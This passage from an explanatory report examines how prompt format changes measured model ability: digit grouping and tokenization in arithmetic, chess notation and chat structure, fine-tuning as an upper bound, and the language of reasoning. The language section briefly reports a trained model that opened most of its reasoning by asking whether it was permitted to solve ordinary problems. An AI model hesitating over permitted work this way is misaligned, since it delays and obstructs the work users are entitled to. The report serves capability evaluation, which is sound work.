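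There is some evidence against this explanation. Gemini did return answers in the punctuation test, and once it had seen worked examples, its remaining mistakes were mainly in the arithmetic. But that test used familiar digits, which may have needed less reasoning. In the tests with other scripts, Gemini could also have found the right results but written them in Hindu-Arabic digits, which the scorer would have rejected. The raw replies and the reasoning-token counts that Google's interface returns for each request would settle the matter. Without them, Gemini's low scores are weak evidence that it couldn't do the arithmetic.

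### Commas, periods and thin spaces

In the second half of the study, the digits were always Hindu-Arabic and only the punctuation changed. The regression for this test compares each punctuation style with the one usual in the United States and Britain. The last column below applies its coefficients to a set of problems on which a model scores 80% in the US and British style, with tokens per digit held fixed.

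| Style | Example | Coefficient | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma groups, decimal point | 922,436.38 | 0 (reference) | 80% |
| Thin-space groups, decimal point | 922 436.38 | −0.991 | 60% |
| Apostrophe groups, decimal comma | 922'436,38 | −1.278 | 53% |
| Indian grouping, decimal point | 9,22,436.38 | −1.342 | 51% |
| Thin-space groups, decimal comma | 922 436,38 | −1.460 | 48% |
| Period groups, decimal comma | 922.436,38 | −2.259 | 29% |

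The style with periods between digit groups, common in continental Europe and Latin America, did worst by a wide margin. Reddy and colleagues found that many similar-looking strings in training data are internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. The style is also ambiguous, because 4.359 on its own could mean either four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine or a little over four. It therefore does not strictly preserve the meaning of a problem unless the prompt explains the convention or another number makes it clear.

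Requiring the answer in the same style as the question lowered accuracy further. A hint that named the decimal mark and the separator recovered most of that loss. Reddy and colleagues call the benefit of hints marginal, but their coefficients imply that the hint roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when the model had to reproduce the style. Two worked examples multiplied the odds by about 12. The examples showed how to read and write the numbers but gave no method for adding or dividing, so the models' trouble was probably with the notation more than the arithmetic.

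The reference style uses commas rather than plain digits, so these coefficients don't measure whether commas help. The best evidence on that question comes from work on tokenization.

### The same text in different tokens

A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one fixed way, called the canonical tokenization, but its vocabulary usually allows many others. The word "cat" might be a single token, but a model could also receive it as "c" and "at", or as three separate letters. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models performed when given such non-canonical tokenizations, which don't change the text a person would read.

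One of their tests used 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta released in 2024, got 36.5% right with the canonical tokenization, which groups digits in threes from the left, and 70.2% when the researchers grouped them in threes from the right. In both conditions, the instructions told the model to reply with only the result, so it had no room for written working. The text of the problems was also the same, and a ten-digit number takes four tokens under either grouping, so the new grouping gave the model no extra information or computation. Few other results are as close to a strict case of an ability hidden by the default format.

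The same model also improved when it read some kinds of text one character at a time. Its accuracy at choosing which of four descriptions matched a piece of code rose from 68.6% to 82.9%, and with 4,800 questions, chance can't explain that gain. Its accuracy also rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting a letter in a word, and from 49.7% to 57.4% at making up words to fit an acronym.

Separate letters would understandably help a model count letters, but the gain on code is harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to the way the code is written. However, splitting text into characters also produces many more tokens, so the model does more computation before it answers. The code test can't separate the two effects, as the digit test can.

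### One sum in both groupings

One of Zheng and colleagues' example problems is 8492079913 + 4877278482, which equals 13369358395. The two groupings divide it as follows:

| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
| Answer | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

With groups from the right, the sum works like ordinary column addition with larger columns:

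- 913 + 482 = 1,395, so the last group is 395, with 1 to carry.
- 079 + 278 + 1 = 358, with nothing to carry.
- 492 + 877 = 1,369, so the next group is 369, with 1 to carry.
- 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

Each group of digits in the answer depends on the two groups above it and a carry of 0 or 1. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it must determine whether 492 + 877 reaches 1,000 before writing 13. The next column alone is usually enough to determine this.

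When digits are grouped from the left, the column sums after carrying are 1,336, 935, 839 and 5. Joined together, they give the correct answer, 13369358395. But the answer has eleven digits and each number being added has ten, so the tokenizer splits the answer in different places. The second token of the answer, 693, combines the 6 at the end of 1,336 with the 93 at the start of 935. The third, 583, combines the 5 from 935 with the 83 from 839. The model therefore has to work out parts of two columns to write one token.

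The problem arises only when the sum has more digits than the numbers being added. If two ten-digit numbers have a ten-digit sum, the left-hand groups line up too. When both numbers are drawn uniformly from the ten-digit range, about 60% of sums have eleven digits.

Another difficulty with grouping digits from the left is that a digit's position within its token does not determine its place value. The units digit is alone in its token in a ten-digit number, shares a token with the tens digit in an eleven-digit number, and is the last of three in a twelve-digit number. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator built into Llama 3.1 8B, notes that the model therefore needs a number's length to identify which token holds a given place value. When digits are grouped from the right, the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units.

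This account of carrying assumes that Llama also wrote its answers in right-hand groups, and Zheng and colleagues don't report whether it did. They found that models generally write canonically tokenized text even when the prompt is tokenized unusually. If Llama did so here, it wrote the answer as 133, 693, 583 and 95 in both conditions. Yet accuracy nearly doubled with right-hand groups in the problem, which would then have lined up with the answer even less well than left-hand groups. Left-hand groups would at least have matched a ten-digit answer.

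Llama may have copied the prompt's grouping when it wrote numbers, or put commas in its answers. Grouping digits from the right may instead help mainly with reading the problem, because it matches the thousands and millions of ordinary written numbers. A record of the output tokens would show which explanation is correct, but the improvement is large enough to be real either way.

### Why commas can do the same job

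Outsiders can usually change token boundaries directly only in models with open weights, because the ordinary interface to a commercial model accepts text and runs its own tokenizer. Inserting commas into a number gets around this restriction, because OpenAI's tokenizer never put a comma and a digit in the same token.

Singh and Strouse used this trick in 2024, mainly on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper alternative to GPT-4. Each prompt included eight worked examples in the same format as the problem. Adding commas raised accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8%, a larger gain than GPT-4's.

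People often write large numbers with commas, so commas might have helped only because the format was common in the model's training data. To test this, Singh and Strouse tried other separators, including dollar signs and hash signs, as in 8#302#080. These worked nearly as well, although hardly anyone writes numbers that way. Separators that grouped the digits from the left did not help and often made the results worse.

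The errors closely match what misaligned groups would produce. When the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings. When the answer was longer, its accuracy with digits grouped from the left fell to 8.25%. In nearly all of these failures, it got the first three digits right but missed the fourth, which begins the answer's second token. The number of carries made no clear difference, so the drop was not simply due to harder sums.

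Singh and Strouse also varied the grouping of the answer, which Zheng and colleagues did not. When GPT-3.5 was given a problem without commas and rewrote it with commas before solving it, it did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less. When the problem had commas but the examples showed answers with digits grouped from the left, accuracy fell as GPT-3.5 followed the examples more closely. With only one such example, it usually kept grouping digits from the right. Llama may have done something similar in the later study, but its only cue to the grouping was the token boundaries, whereas GPT-3.5's prompt contained commas.

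The benefit was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 than in the March version, and it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presumed to be a smaller model. It should also depend on the tokenizer. A model that reads every digit as a separate token has no groups to misalign, so commas should not help it in this way. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which models with single-digit tokens were consistently better at arithmetic.

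### Losses on ordinary tasks and in other languages

Changing the token boundaries usually lowers accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tested three small chat models on 20 standard English benchmarks covering school science, general knowledge, reading and mathematics. With random non-canonical tokenizations, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. With text split into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

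Across three models, 20 benchmarks and two kinds of tokenization, only three of the 120 comparisons with the canonical score show an improvement, and the largest is 2 percentage points. The gains on letter counting and acronyms don't extend to every task that involves letters. One of the benchmarks, CUTE, asks models to manipulate the letters and words in a text, and Llama's score on it fell by 15.3 points when the text was split into single characters.

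The type of model mattered more than the type of task. Given text split into single characters, base models produced near-gibberish such as "haviin" and "hoome", while chat models answered fluently. Zheng and colleagues traced the difference to the first stage of chat training, in which models learn from example instructions and responses. The markers separating the user's message from the reply were essential. When a small model was trained without them, only about 7% of the words it wrote were common English words, compared with 79% when it had them.

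An evaluator who judged the Llama base model by its free answers would have wrongly concluded that it could not read text split into unusual tokens. When prompted to repeat a word split into single characters and correct any typing errors, it got 90.8% right, almost as many as the chat model. But neither model could reliably distinguish a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues think that both models process such text as if it were full of mistakes, and that the base model continues in the same style.

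All 20 benchmarks were in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test in 27 languages on six tasks and found that English was among the least affected. With random tokenizations, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its accuracy on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Google's Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. When the text was split into characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Larger versions of Qwen lost somewhat less than smaller ones.

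Longer token sequences were not the main cause. On a set of school science questions, Ghosh and Jyothi also tested alternative tokenizations that were at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy went from 88.0% to 87.9% in English and rose slightly in French. But it fell from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, so the position of the boundaries matters apart from sequence length.

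Some languages have few other token boundaries to try. Qwen's tokenizer already splits Bengali, Tamil and several other languages into pieces close to single characters, and many Armenian sentences in the test material had only one possible tokenization. Ghosh and Jyothi chose their alternatives at random or split everything into characters. They didn't look for boundaries that might suit a particular task, so their results don't show whether other languages have useful ones, as grouping digits from the right is for long sums.

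### Why most unusual formats hurt and a few help

Changing the format can affect how easily a model reads a problem, works it out and writes the answer. Devanagari digits make reading and writing harder for most models without making the calculation easier, because the columns and carries stay the same. Grouping digits from the right keeps the familiar digits and makes the columns simpler. Random tokenization also makes the text harder to read, and its boundaries would suit the task only by luck.

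Evaluators are therefore unlikely to find better arithmetic by using rare scripts. GPT-4's higher scores with Persian digits in 2023 don't contradict this, because they came from how it worded its replies. A model might still do better with a rare script on a task for which most of the relevant training text uses that script, but none of these studies tested such a task.

The researchers had reasons to expect the successful changes to help. Singh and Strouse expected grouping digits from the left to cause problems before they tried commas. Zheng and colleagues picked four tasks in which they thought different boundaries would help, and accuracy rose in all four. These results are better evidence than the best score from many arbitrary formats. A later section covers how evaluators can choose formats on this basis.

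Still, an evaluator who tries only formats with a well-understood benefit will miss some gains. Reading code one character at a time raised Llama's accuracy by 14 percentage points, although it is slower and unlike anything in the model's normal training, and nobody has shown why it helps.

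## Chess strength that depended on the notation

Format had a larger effect in chess than in arithmetic, where a helpful format raised accuracy by at most a few tens of percentage points. In 2023, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could hardly finish a game without making an illegal move, while a related model that continued text beat experienced players when given a plain record of the game so far.

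### How players write down a game

Chess players record a move by writing a letter for the piece and then the square it moves to, so "Nf3" means a knight moves to f3. Pawns have no letter, so "e4" means a pawn moves to e4. Portable Game Notation (PGN) stores a whole game as a header with the players, their ratings and the result, followed by the moves, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3".

Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) describes a single position instead. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gives the FEN for the position after those three moves:

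`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

Each group between slashes is one row of the board. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits give the number of empty squares. The "b" means Black moves next.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that FEN carries no history, while PGN carries all of it but the reader must replay the moves to find out where the pieces are. A program can convert PGN to FEN but can't recover the game from the FEN, because many games lead to the same position. Strictly speaking, then, swapping one for the other changes the information in the prompt as well as the format. Human players rarely need the history to choose a move, though, and would much rather see the board. OpenAI's 2023 models nevertheless did better with PGN than with FEN.

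Most of the results below use Elo ratings, which turn a difference in strength into an expected score. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76% of the available points, and one rated 400 points above, 91%. Each website or benchmark calculates ratings from its own pool of players, so ratings from different sources are only roughly comparable.

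### ChatGPT and the complete game record

Videos of ChatGPT making absurd illegal moves were popular in 2023, and many people concluded that it didn't know the rules. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that people had been using the wrong prompt. The paper's prompt described ChatGPT as a grandmaster, asked for the next move without commentary, and included the complete game record in every message instead of only the latest move.

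With this prompt, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 played legally for about 20 to 30 moves, at a level the author estimated at about 1000 Elo. It checkmated the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program, on move 22. Against the next setting, it was two queens and a rook ahead on move 33 when it tried to capture its own queen. When the author played it in ordinary conversation, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. GPT-4 depended much less on the prompt and won a game against the author without it.

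There were only a few games, and the prompt changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the complete record made the difference. The author guessed that it did, because game records in the training data mostly aren't split between two speakers in a conversation.

One commenter had GPT-3.5 update the position in FEN as it played, and it made its first illegal move on move 7. This was a harder test than supplying the position each turn, because GPT-3.5 had to write correct FEN as well as read it. Another attempt, with a board drawn in chess symbols, apparently went no better.

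### A model that continued the record

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the non-chat model that also appeared in the multiplication study. It continued a single piece of text. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) described how to make it play by prompting it with an unfinished PGN file and taking its continuation as its move. The file's header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players and gave them ratings of 2900 and 2800.

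Carlini connected the model to the chess site Lichess, and it never played an illegal move in at least a few thousand moves. It came closest after an opponent castled kingside. The game record ended in "O-O", and the model continued with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to queenside castling. A note later added to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* put the model at 1800 to 2000 Elo and withdrew the post's earlier, lower estimate of ChatGPT's ability. A commenter on the post who claimed a rating in the 1900s lost to the model more often than not, but found that it played no better than the chat models in closed positions from unusual openings.

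The model was predicting how a game record would continue, which usually means playing well. When Carlini gave it a record of a well-known joke opening, in which White moves the king out on the second move, the model moved its king out too, one of the worst possible replies.

Carlini also tested the model on puzzles taken from real Lichess games. For each puzzle, a program constructed a second game, legal but bizarre, that ended in the same position. The model solved about half as many puzzles after the bizarre games as after the real ones. A conventional chess program would choose its move from the position, regardless of how the players reached it.

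Carlini offered two explanations. The model may have taken the strange moves as a sign that the players were weak, and predicted weak moves to match. Or the strange moves may have made it lose track of the pieces. Either way, the model showed more of its ability when given a plausible record of a strong game than when given an implausible record, even though the position and the best move were the same.

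### Most models lost, and GPT-4o partly recovered

In November 2024 the blogger dynomight had about a dozen language models, from a small Llama model to OpenAI's newer chat models, play chess against Stockfish on its easiest setting. Almost all of them lost badly. The exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played competitively against Stockfish's lower settings, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024).

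Dynomight kept changing the prompt and within about a week had GPT-4o, a chat model, playing almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, the two changes that helped most were including three examples of a game record with a valid next move and having GPT-4o repeat all the moves so far before giving its own. An evaluator who saw only the earlier results could reasonably have decided that OpenAI's newer models had lost the ability to play chess.

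Three examples can't teach a model chess, though they can show it what sort of answer to give. GPT-4o must already have been able to play, and the original prompt had failed to elicit this ability. Repeating the game resembles the restatement that helped GPT-4 multiply. It also means the model writes its move directly after an unbroken game record, much as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did.

dynomight also found that giving the model a list of its legal moves made its play worse, although the list ruled out every illegal move in advance. Possibly the list made the prompt look less like a game record. Other tests have found that such lists help, but they mostly measured how often a model's moves were legal, whereas dynomight was trying to win games.

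### Chat format, chat training or training data

According to *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a forum summary of the first post, dynomight proposed four explanations:

- Large base models can play chess, but training them to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games than the other models.
- Some model architectures suit chess better than others.
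- Chess competes with the other kinds of data in training.

GPT-4o's recovery counts strongly against the first explanation, at least as stated, because no prompt could have brought back an ability that chat training had destroyed. Chat training could still have made the ability harder to reach. dynomight found a much smaller difference between the base and chat versions of other companies' models, but both versions played badly, so there was little skill for chat training to destroy.

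There is good evidence that OpenAI's training data included a lot of chess. In a December 2023 paper quoted by Willison, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, limited to games between players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the same about GPT-3.5, but a similar collection would fit gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating of 1800 to 2000 rather well.

*OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* estimated the amount of chess in the training data by sampling texts from two OpenAI base models with an empty prompt at temperature 1. With this setup, each kind of document appears roughly in proportion to the probability the model assigns it. About 4% of the texts from davinci-002 were chess games, and about 1% of those from the smaller babbage-002. Game records are short, so chess probably made up a smaller share of the training text than of the documents. OpenAI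 may also have added the games at a later stage of training.

Some of dynomight's readers suspected cheating, and one was ready to bet that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct secretly passed the moves to a chess program. Carlini's results make that very unlikely. A chess program wouldn't answer a joke opening with a joke move, or solve half as many puzzles when only the moves leading to the position changed. The model also failed some trivial puzzles that any chess program would solve.

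The explanation that fits best is that training on many good games in PGN taught OpenAI's models to continue such games well, and that a prompt brings out this ability to the extent that it resembles PGN. Willison noted in November 2024 that no other company's model had yet shown any talent for chess. If those models had seen far fewer games, rewriting the prompt would not have helped.

A much smaller model shows how closely an ability can depend on the notation it was learned in. ChessGPT is an eight-layer model trained only on about 16 million games in PGN, and every check in those games is marked with a plus sign. When researchers removed the sign, according to the blogger Prince, the model had nearly a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move after a check, and almost none of the internal features that normally respond to a check became active. The sign adds no information, since anyone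 who has followed the moves can tell that the king is under attack. But because the sign was always there in training, ChessGPT seems never to have needed to work out checks from the moves alone.

### The same games as one block or as separate messages

A few months before dynomight's posts, Theodore Chapman tested the effect of prompt structure more systematically as part of the MATS programme. The experiment, described in *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), also tested whether fine-tuning removes the effect.

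Chapman took about 6,000 slow games by human players on Lichess, about 500 games between different levels of Stockfish, and about 300 games by two OpenAI models. Chapman stopped each game at a random point after the opening moves and had gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model, supply the next move at temperature 1. The main measure was the share of illegal moves. A second measure, regret, was how much worse the position was after the model's move than after Stockfish's move, according to Stockfish's evaluation.

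The first group of prompts put the whole game record into one user message. Only the wording around it varied:

- Dropping the request to play at a 2000 Elo level made very little difference, and neither did telling the model that it was White, even though that was false half the time.
- Repeating the instruction after the game record greatly reduced illegal moves.
- Adding examples of the output format made the results much worse.

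Dynomight succeeded with examples that showed complete inputs with valid replies, whereas Chapman's examples were three isolated moves. One of them, "aRxd3#", is incorrect notation for "Raxd3#". Chapman's surprising result may therefore reflect a bad example more than a general rule.

The second group of prompts split the same record into a conversation, with White's moves in one side's messages and Black's in the other's. Anyone playing chess with a chatbot would naturally do it this way, so evaluators would probably use this format by default. The model made more illegal moves than with the single block, and its legal moves were worse. One version replaced the notation with phrases such as "knight to c3".

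The rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25% across the prompts that almost always produced output in the form of a chess move. When prompted with an unfinished PGN file, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

These rates add up quickly over a game. If a player makes 40 moves and each has the same independent chance of being illegal, the chance of a completely legal game is:

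- at 0.25% illegal moves, 0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 90%
- at 5%, 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%
- at 25%, 0.75⁴⁰ ≈ 0.001%

The quality of the legal moves differed much less. With the best prompts, Chapman couldn't confidently distinguish the chat model's regret from that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. However, the comparison leaves out positions where any of the models moved illegally, and those tended to be the hard ones.

### After fine-tuning

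Chapman then fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo separately with each prompt, using a method in which the model proposes several moves and trains on the best of them. This removed most of the differences that the wording had caused. The five models trained on the single block had similar rates of illegal moves and usually chose the same move.

The models trained on separate messages remained clearly worse and disagreed with one another more. They matched the moves of the fine-tuned single-block models less often than single-block prompts had before any fine-tuning. Chapman concluded that this training had failed to activate the way of playing that the single block brought out. Even the best fine-tuned model made illegal moves more often than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had no fine-tuning.

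This matters because evaluators often use fine-tuning to estimate the upper limit of a model's ability. They choose a sensible prompt, train the model on good examples in that format, and conclude that nobody with a similar budget could get much more out of it. They are assuming that training in any other sensible format would have led to about the same result. In Chapman's experiment, an evaluator who fine-tuned only on separate messages would have underestimated the model and could not have known this from the score.

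Chapman's original claim went further, holding that a fine-tuned score gives very little information about what many people could achieve by fine-tuning with many different prompts. Commenters objected that the experiment was too narrow to support this. One, who had worked on password-locked models, pointed out that Chapman hadn't reported how many examples the fine-tuning used, how many moves the model generated for each position, or whether repeated training runs gave the same result. OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small set of added weights, which may make it weak. The effect might also be specific to GPT-3.5 and to a notation that appeared an enormous number of times in its training data. A second commenter agreed and added that small changes to any fine-tuning set-up can greatly affect the outcome, so the prompt format may not be the cause.

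The first commenter suggested the post's current, narrower title, which mentions only GPT-3.5 and chess. That title seems right, because the experiment can't rule out that ten times as much training would have closed the gap. There may also be an easier fix. A comment under dynomight's first post cites a tweet by an OpenAI employee as evidence that about 100 training examples brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

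On the other hand, the same procedure made the single-block models converge, so it wasn't too weak in general. An evaluator also has to stop fine-tuning at some point. One counterexample shows that a fine-tuned score isn't automatically an upper limit, but not how often the limit would be wrong. Evaluators could check the limit with fairly little extra compute by fine-tuning again in a format with a different structure, preferably the one most common in the training data.

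Changing the notation used in training doesn't always change the results. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), researchers trained two small open models to play chess by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good moves. The models performed about equally well whether the prompt contained the board position (FEN), the game's moves (PGN) or both. Before training, neither model had shown anything like GPT-3.5's strength with game records, so they may have had no existing ability that depended on the format.

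### Testing base models as well

The chess results support the argument that evaluators should also test the base model, by giving it the beginning of a suitable document and seeing how well it continues. Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining, and most of the documents it learned from were not conversations, so its abilities should be easiest to bring out with text that looks like those documents. A chat prompt adds markers, instructions and turns that rarely surrounded the original material.

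For chess, a suitable document is an unfinished PGN file with a header. Chapman's header described a world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, and recorded a win for whichever side the model was playing. Carlini suspected that the ratings in the header made little difference, but didn't test this. In domains such as biology or computer security, it is much less obvious how an expert document begins, so an evaluator might have to try several kinds.

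The evidence for the argument is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, so it is not a base model. Its success shows that letting a model continue a document helps, but not that skipping the later training does. Chapman couldn't tell whether the chat format or the chat training held gpt-3.5-turbo back. GPT-4o then reached nearly the same strength in the chat format once its reply began with the game record.

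Outside evaluators may also have no suitable model to test. In 2024, Willison described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as OpenAI's last remaining model that continued text instead of chatting. Developers have the base versions of their own models, so they are better placed to run this check. The nearest substitute for everyone else is to have a chat model reproduce the document before continuing it.

### Leading models in 2025 and 2026

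Later models have mostly been mediocre chess players. In a 2025 tournament of eight leading models on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the match, put o3 at about 1200 Elo and Grok at about 800, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown*. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated models against a chess program calibrated to the site chess.com, and the best model reached 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash later took the top places in Kaggle's rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

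*ChessBench* (2026), a July 2026 report on a public benchmark, gave its highest rating, 1149 Elo, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 had 1119. The report doesn't cover the stronger models released since. If the ratings were directly comparable, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 2% against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was rated 1800, and lose almost every game. The two ratings come from different scales, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 650-point gap.

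*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, which Anthropic's Claude wrote for jonathan (2026), concludes that models fail to give legal chess moves because they don't keep track of the board. Its main evidence is that adding a list of legal moves to the prompt raised a Claude Opus model's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The conclusion goes further than this evidence, because the model still failed to give a legal move 27% of the time. With the list, it no longer had to work out where the pieces were to avoid an illegal move, so some of its failures must have had another cause, such as a reply the scoring program couldn't use.

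*ChessArena* (2025) separated illegal moves from unreadable replies, and the difference between them can be very large:

| Model and mode of play | Legal moves listed | Unreadable replies | Illegal moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, standard | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| o3, blindfold | No | 7.4% | 2.1% | 90.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
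| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | No | 0% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

In the standard mode, o3 seemed to fail on more than half its turns, but it almost never played an illegal move. It chose top moves at nearly the same rate in both modes, 78.6% and 77.2%. A benchmark that counted every unusable reply as a chess mistake would have badly underrated it. For Doubao, the list of legal moves prevented most errors but did not improve its choices, since it chose top moves 51.4% of the time with and without the list. That may be why such lists look useful in tests of legality but did not help dynomight.

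There is less evidence on whether the notation itself still matters. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports similar scores for an untrained Qwen2.5 model with an ordinary FEN, a FEN with spaces between the characters, and a board drawn as a grid of text. The paper uses the grid anyway, because the tokenizer merges neighbouring pieces such as "PPP" in an ordinary FEN, so it divides some rows differently from others. The grid had a similar flaw, which was discovered late in training. The tokenizer combined an empty square at the end of a row with the line break into one token, but used two tokens for a pawn and the line break.

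Equal scores across notations aren't good evidence that notation has stopped mattering if the model is weak, because it has no hidden strength for a better format to reveal. The leading models reason before they move, so they can rebuild the board from a game record or rewrite a FEN as a list of pieces, which should make them less dependent on the notation in the prompt. But their ratings come from benchmarks that mostly use a single fixed format. Testing a current model on the same few hundred positions, presented as a plain game record, as a FEN and as separate messages, would show how much of the 1149 rating depends on the format.

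## Questions asked, or reasoned through, in another language

Evaluators can vary the language of the question, the language of the chain of thought, and the culture the question is about. For example, a model might read a question about Korean inheritance law in English, reason about it in Korean, and answer in English. Many experiments change two of these three factors at once, so evaluators can easily attribute a result to the wrong one.

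Translating a question is also a less exact change than altering its digits or commas, because a translator has to decide what each sentence means, and a bad decision can make the question harder or give away the answer.

The language of the instructions hardly affected GPT-4's multiplication. On other tasks, switching from English to another language usually lowers accuracy. The best-supported exception is questions about local rules and customs, which the leading models of mid-2026 answered better in the local language.

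### The language of the chain of thought

Most reasoning models think in English, whatever language the user writes in. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that, on a translated mathematics competition, Qwen-3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models defaulted to reasoning in English, while Qwen-3-235B-Thinking always reasoned in the language of the question. For most models, then, a test in Thai does not measure how well the model reasons in Thai.

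In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's own language. To make open-weight models such as Qwen3-32B reason in the question's language, they instructed the models to use it and wrote the first few words of the reasoning for them. The test sets were MGSM, with 250 school mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 expert-level science questions. They averaged four runs in each condition, so neither language had more attempts.

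Reasoning in English generally produced more correct answers. The difference was small for languages with plenty of training text, such as French, and grew for languages with less. It was also much larger on the science questions than on the school problems.

A model that reasons in English must first translate the question, and it sometimes mistranslates it. On MGSM, such mistakes accounted for 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones, though English reasoning still made fewer errors overall than reasoning in the question's language. These percentages depend on GPT-4o mini, which judged whether reasoning in the question's language would have avoided each mistake.

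Part of the loss in other languages may come from making a model reason in a language it wasn't trained to reason in. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, therefore trained a small model to reason in Japanese, starting from Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra Japanese training. The resulting model reasoned in Japanese even when the questions were in English. It did about as well as English-reasoning models on most of the English benchmarks but worse on Japanese versions of the mathematics and science tests.

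Jinnai's model also did worse than Swallow on everyday moral judgements from Japan (86.7% against 88.3%) and on a test of cultural bias (85.8% against 97.9%). It did worse on moral questions translated from English too, and its training had concentrated on mathematics and code, so the language of its reasoning may not be the cause. As an odd side effect of the training, 85% of the model's reasoning traces began with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem.

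*DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, also found that models did at least as well when the instructions and reasoning were in English as when both were in the question's language. Leading models depended less on English than open-weight models did. The instructions and reasoning changed language together, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

The disadvantage of reasoning in a language other than English seems to shrink when the model has a lot of text to read in that language. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gave models German questions together with German documents. Reasoning in German helped, narrowing the gap with English, but did not reverse it.

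### Models that mix languages

Some models switch languages while reasoning. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview did so in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It averaged about seven switches per problem. When the problems were in English, it mixed languages in 0.6% of its answers. A chat model from the same family, without QwQ's reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mixed languages in 8.8% of its answers to the Chinese versions.

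Li and colleagues tested whether the mixing helped by blocking English words while the model answered the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Extra tries and hindsight cannot explain the drop, because the model had one attempt at each problem in both conditions and decided when to switch languages without knowing the answer. But on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese.

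When the model could write freely, it was about as accurate on the English version of MATH500 as on the Chinese one, and it answered the English problems almost entirely in English. The drop in accuracy when mixing was blocked therefore doesn't mean that testing only in English hides an ability. Mixing languages seems to have raised the model's accuracy on Chinese problems to its English level, perhaps because it knew some terms better in English. Blocking words may also lower accuracy in itself, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

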